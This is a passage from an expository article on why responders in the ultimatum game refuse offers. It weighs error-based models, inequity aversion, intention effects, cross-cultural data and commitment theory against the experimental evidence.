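| 50% | 92% | 94% |

The unrestricted curve fits significantly better (P < 0.001). Responders accept offers of zero much less than half the time, but refusing zero costs them nothing, so this alone doesn't show that they will give up money. The curve also stays below 50 per cent until offers reach about 14 per cent of the sum, so responders refuse small positive offers more often than they accept them, which unbiased mistakes can't explain.

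The exact figures are less certain than the pattern. One experiment, by Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth, supplied 570 of the 1,496 responses, and the curve's value at zero depends partly on its assumed shape. Akdeniz and van Veelen found a similar pattern when they included the highest stakes, which their main analysis left out. Data from the strategy method also contradicted the prediction that responders accept every positive offer at least half the time.

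The same equilibrium predicts proposers' offers poorly. If responders follow the formula, the most profitable offer is zero for λ up to 2. It then rises to a maximum of about 22 per cent when λ is close to 6, and falls again as responders become more reliable. In the model, proposers choose the most profitable offer more often than any other, so the most common offer should never exceed about 22 per cent, but in experiments it is half.

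In another version of the equilibrium, responders choose a minimum acceptable offer instead of reacting to each offer. Responders with lower minimums earn more, so lower minimums should be more common, but the pooled data contradict this too.

*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* adds a simpler objection to explanations based on mistakes. Laboratory subjects know that refusing an offer will cost them money, and they accept the loss to get even with the proposer. This also counts against models of cultural learning in which people pursue money but rarely get the chance to learn that they lose it by refusing.

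### Inequity aversion

In economics, the usual explanation for knowingly refusing money is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known version in 1999. If a responder receives x and the proposer keeps a larger amount y, the responder values the outcome at

x − α(y − x),

where α measures how much the responder dislikes being behind. A second number, β, measures the weaker dislike of being ahead. Refusing leaves both players with nothing, which has a value of zero. For a sum of 1, the responder therefore accepts an offer only if it is at least

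α/(1 + 2α).

If α is 2/3, the minimum acceptable offer is about 29 per cent, close to the laboratory average. As α increases, the minimum approaches one half but never reaches it. Inequity aversion thus explains why people don't insist on more than half, which models of commitment have difficulty explaining. It can also produce almost any distribution of minimums below half, because people can differ in α, so the distribution test can't rule it out.

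But Fehr and Schmidt aimed to describe behaviour in several games, and did not say how the preference evolved. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* argues that the standard models of altruism wouldn't produce this preference. Those models usually lead to Hamilton's rule, under which an individual helps a relative when the relative's gain, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. With a relatedness of one half, the helper gives up 1 if the relative gains more than 2, whether the helper has more or less than the relative.

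The rule can produce general altruism, or general spite where relatedness is negative, but not a person who helps someone when ahead and harms the same person when behind. If money is worth more to those who have little, altruists will favour the poor, but they still won't pay to destroy what the rich have. General spite would explain refusals, but it doesn't fit the trust game, in which many people voluntarily return money to someone who entrusted it to them.

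### Who was responsible for the offer

In the inequity aversion model, utility depends only on the amounts the two players receive. If a responder is offered 2 out of 10, accepting is worth 2 − 6α, no matter who chose the division or what else they could have chosen, and experiments have varied both of these factors.

*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* describes a 1995 experiment by Sally Blount in which responders refused less often when a computer generated the proposal than when it came from the person they were playing with. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) used human proposers and varied what else they could offer. Responders refused an unequal split less often if the proposer's only other option was even more unequal than if the proposer could have offered an equal split.

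Güney and Newell (2013), in *Fairness overrides reputation*, used a game with a small number of possible offers to separate the effect of the division itself from that of the proposer's intentions. Both affected refusals, but intentions mattered more. This suggests that inequity aversion explains only part of why people refuse offers. Blount's responders also refused some offers made by a computer, which intentions can't explain.

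The commitment model fits well with the finding that responders refuse fewer offers when the proposer isn't responsible for them. If refusals evolved because they influence proposers, there is little point in refusing an offer that the proposer couldn't have improved. Refusing also can't influence a computer that picks offers without regard to the responder's temper. On this view, the anger that leads to a refusal should depend on what the proposer could have done instead.

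Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues studied a version in which refusing cancels only the responder's share, while the proposer keeps theirs. A responder offered 2 out of 10 could accept, which is worth 2 − 6α, or refuse and fall 8 behind, which is worth −8α. Accepting is always better under inequity aversion, yet some people refused. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* cites this result against inequity aversion, but commitment in its simplest form also has trouble explaining it, because a proposer who loses nothing from a refusal has no selfish reason to fear it. The commitment account would have to add that anger, once aroused, leads people to refuse even where the threat could have no effect.

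Refusals might also come from a norm that benefits the whole group. Moving money from rich to poor can raise a group's total welfare without changing the amount of money. In an experiment by John Kagel and colleagues, players divided chips that were worth three times as much to one player as to the other. A norm of maximizing total value would have led proposers to give more when the chips were worth more to the responder. They gave less, which suggests that the standards people enforce are partly self-serving.

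### Small-scale societies

Most of these experiments took place in large industrial societies, often with students. Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies play the ultimatum game. According to *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, subjects from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies make higher offers on average, and insist on larger ones before accepting, than people in almost any of the 15.

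The results varied widely. In some societies with less cooperation and less market trade, offers were much lower than in industrial societies, and responders hardly ever refused them. In some of these places, proposers sometimes offered more than half, and responders tended to refuse those offers. A later study by Henrich and colleagues covered 15 populations, including students at Emory University and people in rural Missouri. Akdeniz and van Veelen note that the offer that would have earned proposers the most was relatively high in both American groups, as happens when many responders refuse low offers.

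These findings fit the expectation that people who can't easily find other partners should accept less. But trade also exposes people to strangers, prices and explicit bargaining, so the link with markets supports Skyrms's account of framing and Gale and colleagues' account of learned norms just as well. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure how easily people can find other partners separately from how much they trade.

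Given this variation, and because industrial societies are recent in evolutionary terms, an evolutionary model needn't reproduce offers of 40 per cent exactly. Akdeniz and van Veelen accept this and allow the models some margin on average offers. The distribution test is also limited, because its eight experiments don't include the small-scale societies. In societies where people hardly ever refuse, the most common minimum acceptable offer may well be zero, and errors alone might account for the few refusals.

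The economists Steven Levitt and John List argue that people follow norms more closely in the laboratory than in daily life, and fieldwork by Michael Gurven and Jeffrey Winking suggests the same. If so, responders outside the laboratory may be less demanding than the pooled data suggest. This would matter most for models meant to match the size of minimum acceptable offers. It would matter less for the finding that responsibility affects refusals, because each experiment behind that finding compares one laboratory game with another.

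### Did ancestors play this game?

A model in which refusals evolved for the ultimatum game assumes that people's ancestors often faced something like it. Barrett and colleagues doubted that bargainers in small bands could have ignored their reputations. This objection applies less to reputation and partner-choice models, which include later dealings, and to cultural models in which people learn from present-day bargains.

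Mandal and colleagues suggest joint hunting as a natural example, in which a dominant animal proposes how to divide the reward and the others accept or refuse. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* argues that humans make a living by planning ahead and working together, which often requires one person to act before another responds. It adds that chimpanzee groups are similar to human groups in relatedness and repeated interaction, but that chimpanzees don't refuse unfair proposals as humans do. If so, relatedness and repetition alone wouldn't explain human refusals. This comparison is open to dispute, because Mandal and colleagues cite experiments that found fair behaviour in chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and dogs.

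None of this establishes how often our ancestors faced ultimatums or how much was at stake. Even people who met every day might rarely have had a chance to do each other a great favour or a great wrong, so those dealings could have been almost like single encounters.

### Behaviour carried over from elsewhere

Refusals might instead have developed in other situations and carried over to the laboratory. Researchers have often suggested that they come from repeated bargaining. People who live among acquaintances may find it too much trouble to treat the rare stranger differently. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* objects that experimental subjects respond quite accurately to the probability that a game will continue, so they should be able to recognise a game that ends after one round.

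This objection weakens the idea that people are confused about the rules, but not the idea that they have acquired a standard or a temper they can't set aside. A person may know that they will never meet a stranger again and still be furious at the stranger's insult.

The experiments on responsibility are evidence against the idea that people carry over a fixed dislike of being behind, because such a dislike would apply equally to offers from computers. The results are still consistent with people carrying over their habits of bargaining with other people, since those habits would include judging what the other person could have done.

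The commitment explanation also depends on behavior carrying over from outside the laboratory. In a standard anonymous experiment, the proposer can't see the responder's face or learn how that person has behaved before, so a disposition to refuse can't improve the offer, however useful it may be elsewhere. To explain refusals in the laboratory, we therefore need to know which outside situations make refusing worthwhile, and we can't learn that from the distribution of minimum acceptable offers.

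### The gap between offers and minimums

Models that give refusals a benefit are compatible with a peak above zero, but in many of them, including the spatial models, minimums are much closer to offers than in the laboratory. In the partner-choice simulations in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, the curves of minimums and accepted rewards over time could not be told apart by eye.

The model of Gale and colleagues does better in this respect. With offers at 22.5 per cent and minimums spread evenly up to that level, minimums average 12.5 per cent. A successful model may therefore need both noise, which would explain the variety among responders, and some benefit to refusing, which would explain why so many are demanding.

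Laboratory groups show a similar gap between offers and minimums. In the experiments reported in *Equal status in Ultimatum Games promotes rational sharing*, offers were fairer when subjects had fixed neighbours than when they mixed freely, but responders' minimums stayed low and roughly constant throughout. Proposers moved towards the offer that would earn them the most against their neighbours. In a varied group, that was often an offer high enough for the most demanding neighbour to accept. In the spatial models, clusters of players who refuse low offers make offers rise, but such clusters played no part in the experiments.

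### Why passing the test doesn't establish commitment

The distribution test rules out models in which refusals survive only because errors or unbiased mutations keep reintroducing them. A model passes if refusing brings some benefit somewhere, so models based on commitment, reputation, partner choice or rivalry in small groups can all pass. Models based on inequity aversion can also pass, whatever the aversion's origin.

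Passing the test is also only weak evidence for the commitment model, because Akdeniz and van Veelen didn't estimate observability from the laboratory data or fit the model's distribution to the observed one. They do argue from parsimony that commitment could explain both why people refuse money in the ultimatum game and why they return it in the trust game, whereas the unequal cost of mistakes can't explain why they return it. This is a reason to pursue the idea, but the two behaviours may have different causes.

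Evidence specific to commitment would have to show that other people recognise demanding responders and treat them better. The distribution test uses minimums that people state in advance, and observers in the experiment by van Leeuwen and colleagues failed to detect this kind of refusal. A more direct study would measure people's minimums in the laboratory and then follow their dealings with people who know them, to see whether they gain more from better offers than they lose by refusing.
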